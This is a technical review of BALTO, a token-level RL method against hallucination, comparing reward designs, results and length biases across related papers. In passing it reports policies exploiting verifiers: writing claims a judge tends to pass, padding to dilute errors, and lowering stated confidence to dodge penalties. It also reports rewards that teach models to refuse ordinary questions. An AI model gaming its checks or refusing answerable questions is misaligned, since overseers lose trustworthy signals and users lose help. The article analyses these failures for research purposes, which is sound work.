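BALTO (Balanced Token-Level Policy Optimization) penalizes a false claim only at the tokens that make it false, whereas RLFR leaves the claim unpenalized and rewards its repair. Li and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tencent and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) posted BALTO in June 2026.

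BALTO started from a pilot study of Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions with supplied documents. On average, only 2.77 percent of an answer's tokens were hallucinated (median 1.87 percent), but groups with five or more ungrounded answers out of eight accounted for 76.6 percent of all hallucinations. In such groups, a pass-or-fail reward penalizes whole answers that are mostly correct, or gives no signal if all eight fail.

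### From a false claim to its wrong tokens

The verifier is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model prompted to act as a strict auditor. In a single call, it lists the claims in an answer, finds the matching text in the documents and labels each claim as correct, contradicted or fabricated. A claim absent from the documents counts as fabricated, so BALTO penalizes unsupported text as well as contradictions.

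For each false claim, the verifier also copies the smallest wrong segment. In the claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", that segment is "11.4%" if the documents give a different figure. A program then finds the segment in the answer and maps it to tokens. If an exact search fails, the program searches again, ignoring differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation.

Each token gets one of three labels. Tokens in a wrong segment are labeled wrong, tokens in a supported claim are labeled supported, and all others are neutral, including the harmless words around "11.4%". A token in both a supported claim and a wrong segment is labeled wrong. If the verifier can't isolate the error, the whole claim is labeled wrong. This fallback matters for errors of omission, such as leaving out the condition under which a figure holds, because no single token is incorrect.

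Asking the verifier for the segments adds little time, because it has already identified the errors. On 15 sample answers, the request lengthened checking by 3 percent, or 0.12 seconds per answer. Li and colleagues estimate that this adds about 1 percent to the time for a training step.

### The balanced rule

BALTO sets each token's advantage directly from these labels:

advantage of a wrong token = −1

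advantage of a supported token = number of wrong tokens / number of supported tokens

advantage of a neutral token = 0

A grounded answer has no wrong tokens, so every advantage is zero. If an answer has wrong tokens but no supported ones, only the penalty applies.

For example, in a 200-token answer with 6 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each wrong token gets −1 and each supported token gets 6/40, or +0.15. The penalties sum to −6 and the credits to +6, so the answer as a whole gets no net push up or down. The next table compares this with basic GRPO, assuming the answer has an advantage of −1, and with a version of BALTO that penalizes whole claims. It assumes the 6 wrong tokens belong to two false claims that total 24 tokens.

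| Tokens in the answer | Basic GRPO | BALTO | BALTO with whole-claim penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 18 others in the false claims | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 40 supported | −1 | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| 136 outside any claim | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing whole claims would reduce the number of harmless tokens penalized from 194 to 18, but it would also quadruple the credit for supported text, because the credit has to match a larger penalty. Locating the error precisely keeps both the penalty and the credit small.

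BALTO then uses the clipped update from GRPO, dividing each answer's total by its combined number of wrong and supported tokens, which is 46 in this example. Adding true facts to an ungrounded answer spreads its total credit of 6 over more tokens without increasing it, but the larger divisor reduces the weight of each wrong token.

### What the rule doesn't teach

BALTO uses GRPO's update but does not compare the answers in a group. A refusal and a fully grounded answer both get zero advantage. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a refusal sampled alongside seven ungrounded answers would get a large positive advantage if the verifier passed it. BALTO removes that direct incentive to refuse, but it also gives no direct encouragement to fully grounded answers.

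One drawback of BALTO is that it penalizes only the tokens where an error appears, even if earlier tokens led to it. For example, if a policy often gets percentages wrong, the problem may start several words earlier with "declined by", which has to be followed by a figure. Those words are neutral, so they receive no penalty. In Fine-Grained RLHF and RLFH, PPO carries part of a penalty back to earlier tokens, which can make the policy less likely to start a sentence it is likely to get wrong. Li and colleagues suggest using BALTO's values as token rewards in PPO, but they have not tested this.

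A supported token also earns credit only when the same answer contains an error. If a true introduction tends to be followed by invented figures, BALTO reinforces the introduction only when the figures are wrong. This shouldn't matter much if supported statements and errors occur together by chance, but BALTO could reinforce supported text that regularly leads to errors.

*FARCA* (2026), posted two months after BALTO, combines each answer's overall advantage with verdicts on individual facts, giving more weight to more reliable verdicts. A contradicted fact can then get a negative advantage even in a good answer, and a supported fact can get a positive one even in a bad answer. FSPO makes similar corrections by reversing the sign of the advantage, whereas BALTO discards the overall advantage.

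### Results in six settings

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B separately on FinLLM-Eval, RAGTruth and ConFiQA. ConFiQA contains documents made to contradict real-world facts, so a grounded answer has to repeat what the document says even when the document is false.

The main measure, faithfulness, is the share of answers without any hallucinated claims. The second, informativeness, is the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. Multiplying the two gives the Q-Score:

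Q-Score = faithfulness × informativeness

The GRPO baselines used the same verifier as BALTO. Binary GRPO gave an answer a reward of 1 if it was grounded and 0 otherwise, while claim-share GRPO used the share of supported claims as the reward. For FSPO, Li and colleagues also used the claim share as the reward, but reversed a claim's advantage when it conflicted with the claim's verdict. Each cell below gives faithfulness, informativeness and Q-Score, in that order. The untrained model's informativeness is 100 percent by definition, so its Q-Score equals its faithfulness.

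| Model and test | Untrained | Binary GRPO | Claim-share GRPO | FSPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ConFiQA | 68.2 | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 |
| 8B, RAGTruth | 40.4 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 |
| 8B, FinLLM-Eval | 34.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 |
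| 4B, ConFiQA | 80.3 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 | unclear | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 |
| 4B, RAGTruth | 62.2 | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | unclear | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 |
| 4B, FinLLM-Eval | 57.1 | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | unclear | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 |

FSPO's results for the 4B model are unclear because the published table appears to repeat FSPO's 8B row. The repeated numbers would put FSPO's Q-Score well above BALTO's on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. That contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that BALTO beat every trained baseline on Q-Score, by an average of 2.7 points over the best baseline in each setting.

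BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all six settings, but its lead over the best baseline ranged from 0.8 to 6.7 points. Much of the improvement over the untrained models doesn't require token labels. Claim-share GRPO raised the 8B model's faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval from 34.6 to 91.7 percent, and BALTO raised it to 92.5. BALTO had a clearer advantage there in how many of its answers kept as many claims as before.

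Among the whole-answer rewards, claim-share GRPO had a higher Q-Score than binary GRPO in five of the six settings, usually because its answers contained more claims. It trailed by 12.5 points in the sixth, the 4B model on ConFiQA.

Results were similar with Llama-3.1-8B. On RAGTruth, BALTO reached a Q-Score of 66.8, compared with 63.8 for FSPO and 48.9 for claim-share GRPO. On FinLLM-Eval, it scored 48.4, while FSPO and claim-share GRPO both scored 47.3. That one-point lead could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

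### When the Q-Score falls below the untrained model's

BALTO lowered the 4B model's Q-Score on two tests, from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. Faithfulness rose by more than 31 points on both, but many answers had fewer claims than the untrained model's.

The comparison favors the untrained model, which gets full marks for informativeness because its answers are compared with themselves. If it answered each question again with random sampling, the new answer would have at least as many claims as the first only somewhat more than half the time, so the new answers would probably have a much lower Q-Score than 62.2 or 57.1. On FinLLM-Eval, though, BALTO's informativeness was 42.1 percent, so its answers had fewer claims than the untrained model's more than half the time.

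Informativeness counts false claims as well as true ones, so an answer with fewer claims does not necessarily give less information. If the untrained model makes ten claims, one of them invented, an answer that drops only the invented claim scores zero, while an answer that replaces a true claim with a false one keeps its full score. Losing one claim out of ten also scores the same as losing nine.

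The Q-Score multiplies two averages, so it can also be above zero when no answer is both grounded and detailed. If half the answers are grounded but short and the other half are detailed but ungrounded, the Q-Score is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. Computing a score for each answer before averaging would avoid this.

As a rough check on overall quality, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged pairs of answers in both orders on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The 8B baselines won 34 to 47 percent of their comparisons against BALTO. Ties counted as losses for the baselines, so these figures somewhat overstate BALTO's lead. With the 4B model on FinLLM-Eval, claim-share GRPO won 57.7 percent of its comparisons against BALTO, although its answers were less faithful.

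### How far to trust the faithfulness scores

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both labeled tokens during training and measured faithfulness afterwards. Models trained with BALTO or any of the GRPO baselines could have learned to write claims that it tends to pass, and the evaluation would count these as improvements. This overlap doesn't obviously favor BALTO over claim-share GRPO, but it could inflate the gains of both.

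Comparisons with larger models are also harder to interpret because only the 8B model was trained on this verifier's judgments of which claims are supported. On RAGTruth, the trained 8B model scored 98.4 percent for faithfulness, compared with 96.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 88.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode. Both larger models scored higher than it did on FinLLM-Eval.

A second measure on ConFiQA raises doubts about the 4B results. Its accuracy score rises when an answer matches the document's counterfactual statement and falls when it matches the real-world fact:

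accuracy = (share matching the document − share matching the real-world fact + 100) / 2

BALTO training raised the 4B model's score from 36.8 to 38.6. At that score, the model's answers matched the real-world fact more often than the document, by 22.8 percentage points. So at least 22.8 percent of its answers matched a fact that the document was supposed to contradict, yet the verifier found hallucinations in only 1 percent. Either the verifier missed many of these conflicts, or the matching procedure counted answers that mentioned the real fact for another reason. The 8B model improved more convincingly, from 70.6 to 80.2.

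Another benchmark, MT-RAG, doesn't depend on the verifier, because it compares the words of each answer with those of a reference answer. BALTO raised token precision from 35.0 to 40.8 percent and recall from 44.7 to 47.4 percent, and did better than claim-share GRPO and FSPO on both. Since recall also rose, the answers didn't gain precision simply by leaving material out. However, word overlap is a crude measure of factual accuracy, because one wrong digit barely affects it.

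### Penalties without credit, and credit without balance

Li and colleagues tested the balancing credit by replacing it with fixed values of 0, 0.3 and 1 per supported token. The table shows faithfulness, informativeness and Q-Score for each level of credit.

| Test | Balanced credit | No credit (penalty only) | Credit of 0.3 | Credit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 | 91.3 / 92.2 / 84.2 | 84.0 / 93.2 / 78.3 | 76.3 / 90.2 / 68.8 |
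| RAGTruth | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 86.0 / 64.0 / 55.0 | 56.0 / 81.3 / 45.5 | 72.2 / 89.8 / 64.8 |
| FinLLM-Eval | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 78.2 / 36.1 / 28.2 | 40.6 / 62.4 / 25.3 | 49.6 / 77.4 / 38.4 |

Penalties alone account for most of the gain in faithfulness. On RAGTruth, for example, they raised the 8B model's faithfulness from 40.4 to 86.0 percent. This fits how a penalty changes next-token probabilities. Suppose the policy gives the wrong figure a probability of 0.5, the right figure 0.3 and a vague word such as "sharply" 0.2, treating each as one token. A penalty on the wrong figure lowers the raw score behind its probability in proportion to 0.5 and raises the other two scores in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. The right figure gains most because it was already more likely than the vague word. If the vague word had been more likely than the right figure, it would have gained more. *The Surprising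 Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives related formulas for penalties in reasoning tasks.

Penalties can also suppress correct text that resembles the penalized text. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics problems, making a single GRPO update for each question and measuring how the probability of the correct answers changed. It often rose only slightly, and sometimes fell. When they removed all the penalties, the probability of many of these answers rose several times as much.

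The wrong answers responsible were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, so GRPO was penalizing steps that the correct answers also used. This supports BALTO's premise that a penalty on a whole answer harms its correct parts. However, removing penalties entirely lowered average performance by 1.3 percent, whereas reducing the penalty only on the most harmful tokens improved it.

In ordinary GRPO, good answers partly undo this damage by raising the probability of the same correct tokens. *TTPO* (2026) points out that training only on bad answers removes this correction. BALTO without credit has the same problem on a smaller scale, since penalties on a few wrong tokens can still lower the probability of similar supported text. The balancing credit counteracts this effect within each answer, which may be why it raised informativeness on FinLLM-Eval from 36.1 to 57.9 percent.

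Models trained with larger fixed credits made far more errors. In the six-token example, a credit of 0.3 totals +12 against a penalty of −6, and a credit of 1 totals +40. In both cases, training mainly encourages the policy to write more of what it already writes. Faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval fell to 40.6 percent with a credit of 0.3, only six points above the untrained model.

These results show that a credit of 0.3 is too large, but they don't show that the credit has to balance the penalty exactly. If half of an answer's tokens are supported and 2.77 percent are wrong, the balanced credit is about 0.06, a fifth of the smallest positive value tested. A fixed credit of 0.05 might have worked nearly as well. The results are also erratic, since faithfulness on RAGTruth was 16 points higher with a credit of 1 than with 0.3. Repeated training runs would show how much of that difference is due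 to chance.

Li and colleagues describe the two positive fixed credits as an adaptation of RLFH, but the resemblance is loose. For Llama, RLFH rewards a correct statement with 0.2 and penalizes a wrong one by 2.2, a much smaller ratio of credit to penalty than either BALTO variant uses. RLFH also places each statement's reward on a single token and uses PPO.

### When the labels are wrong

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier's mistakes can put penalties and credits on the wrong tokens, especially when claims are implicit or the evidence is ambiguous. BALTO's rule has a useful property when such mistakes are random. For the six-token example, the table shows the average advantage of tokens that are really wrong or really supported when the verifier mislabels 20 percent of them at random.

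| Labeling errors | Average for a wrong token | Average for a supported token |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | +0.15 |
| 20% of supported tokens labeled wrong | −1.00 | +0.15 |
| 20% of wrong tokens labeled supported | −0.78 | +0.12 |
| Both | −0.72 | +0.11 |

False alarms don't change the averages. Eight supported tokens get −1 by mistake, but the larger total penalty raises the credit for the other 32 to about +0.44. With penalties alone, the same false alarms would give supported tokens an average of −0.20 and a larger total penalty than the tokens that are actually wrong. Balancing also protects grounded answers, where random false alarms cancel out on average.

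Individual updates become noisier under BALTO, and a missed error is worse than it would be under a penalty alone. If the verifier labels an invented figure as supported and finds another error in the same answer, the invented figure receives credit.

Experiments with code suggest that the pattern of a verifier's errors matters as well as their rate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on short Python problems and reversed some of the test results. With correct results, the best validation score averaged 0.900. Reversing every result for 10 percent of the groups, each made up of answers to the same problem, lowered it only to 0.891, while reversing every result for 10 percent of individual answers lowered it to 0.864. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of all its advantages, but the other groups still provide correct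 training signals. Errors in individual answers distort the comparisons within a group. BALTO makes no such comparisons, so its tolerance for noise could be quite different.

Balancing can't offset consistent verifier errors, such as always rejecting rounded figures. Errors that the policy can exploit are worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect verifiers and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong approvals that a policy can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse.

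They also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, because the errors can change as the policy does.

### Does the theory explain the results?

Li and colleagues offer two theorems. The first concerns variance, which here means how much the update fluctuates for answers with the same pattern of labels. It assumes that each token's contribution to the update varies by a similar amount and that the average correlation between tokens is not negative. BALTO then has lower variance than binary GRPO if:

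4 × average of (number of wrong tokens)² < number of tokens in the answer

A 200-token answer with 6 wrong tokens meets the condition, since 4 × 6² is 144, which is less than 200. But the left side grows with the square of the number of wrong tokens. If 2.77 percent of tokens are wrong in every answer, the condition fails beyond about 326 tokens, with about nine of them wrong. It fails at shorter lengths if the share of wrong tokens varies between answers, as it did in the pilot. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of wrong tokens is not enough to guarantee the condition.

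The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so BALTO may still have lower variance in longer answers. But the theorem leaves out clipping and the division by token count. In the example, GRPO divides by all 200 tokens and BALTO by only the 46 it labels, which makes BALTO's updates larger. With these divisors included, the theorem's bounds no longer guarantee that BALTO has lower variance, even for this short answer.

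During training on RAGTruth, BALTO's average gradient size was 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the whole-answer methods. This agrees with the theorem's prediction of steadier training, but BALTO's gradient would be smaller even if it were no less noisy, because most of its advantages are zero or close to it and grounded answers contribute nothing. A better test would compare the gradient's fluctuations with the size of the average update.

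The second theorem concerns the beginning and end of training. When grounded answers are very rare, the expected update from binary GRPO approaches zero, while BALTO still corrects each wrong token. This fits the pilot, where most hallucinations came from groups in which most answers failed. The argument is weaker for claim-share GRPO, which can still distinguish ungrounded answers with different shares of supported claims.

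At the other extreme, under the theorem, GRPO's penalty for a rare ungrounded answer grows without limit as the policy improves, but only in an idealized version with an infinitely large group. Deng and colleagues also derive the weights for finite groups. With eight answers, the largest possible penalty is −2.65, which is still harsh.

Li and colleagues also state that BALTO's advantages always stay between −1 and +1, but their proof assumes that wrong tokens are far fewer than supported ones. Neither the formula nor the appendix includes a cap, so an answer with 30 wrong tokens and 5 supported ones would give each supported token an advantage of +6. If those five tokens were a company's name and the year, training would strongly reinforce the least useful part of a mostly invented answer. Such answers should be rare at the error rates in the pilot, and clipping limits how far one batch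 can raise a token's probability. A designer could also cap the credit at 1, but the penalties would then outweigh the credit in the worst answers.

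## The same answers scored under different length rules

Published designs divide the penalty by different quantities, or don't divide it at all, and that choice can determine which answer scores highest. The table applies six scoring rules to five hypothetical answers. Answer A makes ten claims, two of them unsupported. B doubles every count in A. C is A plus five sentences with no factual claims, such as "This is a fascinating topic". D makes one supported claim, and E declines to answer.

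| | A | B: doubled | C: padded | D: one fact | E: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 200 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Sentences | 5 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims (unsupported) | 10 (2) | 20 (4) | 10 (2) | 1 (0) | 0 |
| Unsupported tokens | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Error count** | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unsupported share of tokens** | −6% | −6% | −3% | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of +1 or −1 per sentence** | +1 | +2 | +6 | +1 | +1 |
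| **Mean of +1, 0 or −1 per sentence** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Supported claims / (all claims + 1)** | 0.727 | 0.762 | 0.727 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **All-or-nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is the factuality rule from Fine-Grained RLHF before weighting, and the mean is the sentence term from FSPO. The fifth rule is the precision term in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and the last follows binary RAR. The share of unsupported tokens is hypothetical as a reward, since Li and colleagues report it only as a measurement of how much of an answer is hallucinated.

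The scores assume a perfect verifier and that each unsupported claim has its own sentence. Scoring the refusal requires further assumptions. Its one sentence scores +1 under the sum because it contains no factual error, but it counts as neutral under the mean and scores 0. The refusal passes the all-or-nothing test because binary RAR gives full marks for expressing uncertainty.

The table also assumes that the evidence contradicts A's two errors. If the evidence doesn't mention them, FSPO counts those sentences as neutral, and the mean rises to 0.6 for A and 0.3 for C. Binary RAR would then pass A, B and C.

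### What padding and doubling do

Answer C has the same errors as answer A, but its padding halves the penalty when the penalty is divided by the number of tokens. The sum of sentence scores rises from +1 for A to +6 for C, because each sentence of padding passes the classifier. The padding contains no claims, so it doesn't change the error count, the precision term or the result of the all-or-nothing rule.

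FSPO's sentence term is a mean, so padding moves an answer's score towards zero. This discourages padding in mostly accurate answers and rewards it in mostly inaccurate ones. Padding lowers A's score from 0.2 to 0.1, but adding five empty sentences to an answer with one true sentence and four false ones would raise its score from −0.6 to −0.3.

B contains eight more supported claims than A and two more unsupported ones. B scores twice as badly as A under the error count, twice as well under the sum, and the same after dividing by tokens or sentences. The right ranking depends on whether the user wanted the extra detail, but none of these rules uses the question as an input.

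If GRPO compared the five answers as one group, scoring by the sum would put only the padded answer C above the group mean, so training would make C more likely and the other four less likely. With the precision term, training would favor A, B and C over D, although D is the only one of the four without an error. Scoring by the mean would favor only D. The error count, the token share and the all-or-nothing rule would all favor D and the refusal, E, so half the rules would encourage the policy to refuse.

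### How sure the policy must be to add a claim

The next table shows the probability of being right above which adding a new sentence raises the expected score. The sentence has one claim and ten tokens, three of which are wrong if the claim is false. In the last column, the sentence is added to a version of A with both errors corrected.

| Rule | Starting from A | Starting from A, corrected |
|---|---|---|
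| Error count | Never worth adding | Never worth adding |
| Unsupported share of tokens | 80% | Never worth adding |
| Sum over sentences | 50% | 50% |
| Mean over sentences | 60% | Never worth adding |
| Supported claims / (all claims + 1) | 73% | 91% |
| All-or-nothing | No effect | Never worth adding |

Once an answer is fully grounded, only the sum and the precision term give the policy any reason to risk another claim.

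### Why silence can tie with a full answer

A pure penalty gives every grounded answer a score of zero, whether it contains fifty correct facts or none. An all-or-nothing reward gives all of these answers a score of 1. Under either rule, only a separate term, such as the drift penalty or a reward for coverage, can make an answer with facts score higher than one without.

BALTO has the same tie by design. Li and colleagues gave grounded answers a score of zero so that the policy would not pad its answers with safe claims. The balancing credit in ungrounded answers still affects how much the policy writes. When they halved it, the share of the 8B model's financial answers with at least as many claims as before training fell from 57.9 to 43.4 percent. Doubling it lowered that share to 54.1 percent and also reduced faithfulness from 92.5 to 90.2 percent.

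The precision term behaves differently, because the 1 in its denominator works as a bonus for length:

| Supported claims, with no errors | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision term | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

This bonus may explain why training on precision need not shorten answers, but that is an inference from the formula, since Meta's team reports no run without the added 1. Suppose a policy can write 40 claims that are 75 percent reliable, only its ten most reliable claims at 95 percent, or a single claim at 99 percent. The expected scores are 0.73, 0.86 and 0.50. Without the 1, the single claim would score highest, at 0.99. The bonus therefore discourages the shortest answers but still allows a cut from 40 claims to ten.

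The bonus is too small to explain why answers got longer. At the lengths in Meta's experiment, going from 30 to 40 claims that are each 70 percent reliable adds less than 0.006 to the score.

Whether the answers grew longer depends on which earlier model they are compared with. Training with the precision term alone produced answers with more supported claims than the untrained model's, but the total number of claims, supported and unsupported, fell from 45.6 to 40.1. GRPO started from the supervised model, whose answers had roughly 31 claims, as estimated from its average precision. Compared with that model, reinforcement learning made answers longer. In Meta's plot, answer length rises sharply early in training and then levels off.

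BALTO's claim-share baseline is a counterexample, since about half of the 8B model's financial answers had fewer claims than the untrained model's. Li and colleagues count all claims, true or false, so Meta's policy might also have done worse on that measure. The two experiments also differ in their questions, their evidence, and how the training algorithm handles length.

### The division inside GRPO

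Even a reward with no divisor can favor some lengths, because standard GRPO divides again. It averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so the push on each token is:

push per token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that dividing each answer's loss by its length biases training. It favors brevity among answers with a positive advantage, because short ones get a stronger push per token, and length among answers with a negative advantage, because long ones get a weaker penalty per token.

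Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum answer length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation:

push per token = (reward − mean reward of the group) / constant

The next table applies both formulas to the five answers, using the error count as the reward and 200 as the constant. The last two columns are in thousandths.

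| Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage | Push per token, GRPO | Push per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −0.27 | −2.7 | −2 |
| B | −4 | −1.60 | −8.0 | −12 |
| C | −2 | −0.27 | −1.3 | −2 |
| D | 0 | +1.07 | +107 | +8 |
| E | 0 | +1.07 | +107 | +8 |

A and C have the same reward, but under GRPO the six wrong tokens in C each receive half the penalty of those in A. So even if a designer scores answers by error count to make padding useless, padding still reduces the penalty on each wrong token. Dr. GRPO removes this effect and also reduces the advantage of short answers. Each token of the refusal gets a push 40 times as strong as each token of A under GRPO, compared with four times under Dr. GRPO.

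DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains. Tokens in A and C would then also get equal pushes. BALTO's divisor leaves out neutral tokens, so the empty sentences in C would change nothing.

### How much the division matters in practice

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but when the reward gains slowed, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five benchmarks, incorrect responses were much shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, with no loss of reasoning performance.

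Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that on Countdown, a number puzzle, responses grew faster and stayed longer when GRPO divided by the standard deviation. The growth also appeared in training on negative advantages alone, but not on positive ones alone. Some of the growth that researchers attribute to dividing by length may therefore come from dividing by the standard deviation.

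Two other papers offer weaker evidence. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation of the length bias and reports that a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it learned from incorrect responses as well as correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that one small model's incorrect responses were longer than its correct ones under GRPO. But harder problems tend to produce both longer responses and more errors, so that pattern alone doesn't show the division caused the length.

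The length term may matter less for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on good and bad responses, then repeated the comparison with the corrected version of GRPO and found the same performance trends.

PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but its code often does. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations and found the division in all of them. They suspect it is left over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training text has the same length. Designs that use PPO, such as Fine-Grained RLHF and RLFH, could have the same bias if their code divides by length. Many newer methods omit the division. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists seven besides Dr. GRPO.

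All of these experiments concern reasoning problems with checkable answers. With a hallucination penalty, GRPO would favor short grounded answers and long ungrounded ones, so the two biases could partly cancel. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used Dr. GRPO's loss, which may be another reason its answers did not shrink. FSPO kept the division by length, but so did the GRPO baseline whose answer lengths it resembled, so that comparison doesn't isolate the division's effect. A direct test would train the same factuality reward with and without the division.

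### A reward that shrank long answers

In December 2025, researchers at Peking University and Xiaomi reported a clear case of shrinking answers in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained MiMo-7B, a Xiaomi model, and Qwen3-4B on a mixture of short questions and questions that call for long answers. For some of the long questions, the policy could read a source text of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens. For the others, only the verifier could see the documents. The reward for a long answer was:

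reward = all claims supported (1 or 0) − 0.2 × formatting error − 0.2 × lack of detail

The last term is 1 for an answer with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some and 0 for a rich one. Detail can raise the reward by at most 0.2, while a single unsupported claim lowers it by 1. A bare answer that is certain to be supported gets 0.8. A rich answer has a higher expected reward only if it is more than 80 percent likely to contain no unsupported claims. If it makes 20 independent claims, each would need to be about 98.9 percent likely to be supported.

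Training changed the policies as this arithmetic suggests. The next table shows supported and unsupported claims per answer before and after training, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracies. In these runs, the policy also wrote a summary of its reasoning for the verifier to check.

| Model and test | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
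| MiMo, FACTS Grounding | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 | 35.0% → 79.4% |
| MiMo, FActScore | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 | 1.0% → 10.0% |
| MiMo, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 | 32.0% → 51.5% |
| Qwen, FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 | 47.1% → 79.4% |
| Qwen, FActScore | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | 5.0% → 44.2% |
| Qwen, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 38.0% → 73.0% |

Errors fell steeply in all six cases, but supported claims also fell in five. The loss was largest on FACTS Grounding, where MiMo's answers lost seven supported claims but fewer than two unsupported ones. Qwen's biographies (the FActScore test) were the exception, with more supported claims than before and far fewer invented ones.

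The last column makes the trained models look more accurate than they are because an answer with no claims counts as correct. The team estimates that the trained Qwen models refused about 30 percent of the FActScore questions, so refusals could make up most of the 44.2 percent. It estimates that MiMo refused about 20 percent, twice its share of fully correct answers in the table. Either some of those refusals also contained unsupported claims, or the estimate comes from a different version of the model.

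Refusing was also easier to learn than answering correctly. On TriviaQA, a set of short questions, MiMo's hallucination rate fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy barely changed and rose clearly only later. On short questions, a refusal earned 0.1, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so even a small reward was enough to teach refusal.

The team also tried replacing the all-or-nothing term with the share of supported claims. Claim accuracy was slightly higher, but the share of fully correct answers improved little, particularly on FActScore.

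### Three remedies, and a separate charge for length

The first of three remedies, the penalty for lack of detail, did not stop answers from getting shorter. The second gave a reward of 1 when a judge, told to ignore accuracy, found the policy's answer more informative than the untrained model's. It did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. The team suspects that the untrained model's long answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge preferred the policy's shorter, more accurate ones. If so, the judge did not follow its instruction.

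The third remedy scored each answer by its number of claims divided by the number in the untrained model's answer, capped at 1. It made answers longer late in training but gave the lowest accuracy of the three remedies on all three tests. This is likely because an invented claim raises the ratio as much as a true one, whereas the detail term in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* counts only supported claims. The team concludes that the choice depends on whether an application needs concise, accurate answers or can tolerate more errors in exchange for detail.

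*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, long-windedness, in models that answer questions about images. Its reward subtracts 0.05 × answer length / 512 instead of dividing by length. A separate penalty for unsupported spans uses the model's stated confidence in each span. It is (confidence − verdict)², averaged over spans and multiplied by 0.2, where the verdict is 1 for a supported span and 0 otherwise. With a stated confidence of 0.9 throughout, two unsupported spans out of ten give a penalty of 0.034. Adding ten correct spans and 100 tokens would reduce this penalty by 0.016 and add only about 0.010 to the length penalty, so diluting the errors still raises the reward slightly. Lowering the confidence on the two false spans to 0.1 would remove nearly all of the span penalty without removing either error. The span penalty seems to help, since an image-description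 score fell from 80.5 to 77.4 without the span confidences. Ding and colleagues report no run without the length penalty, so its effect is unknown.
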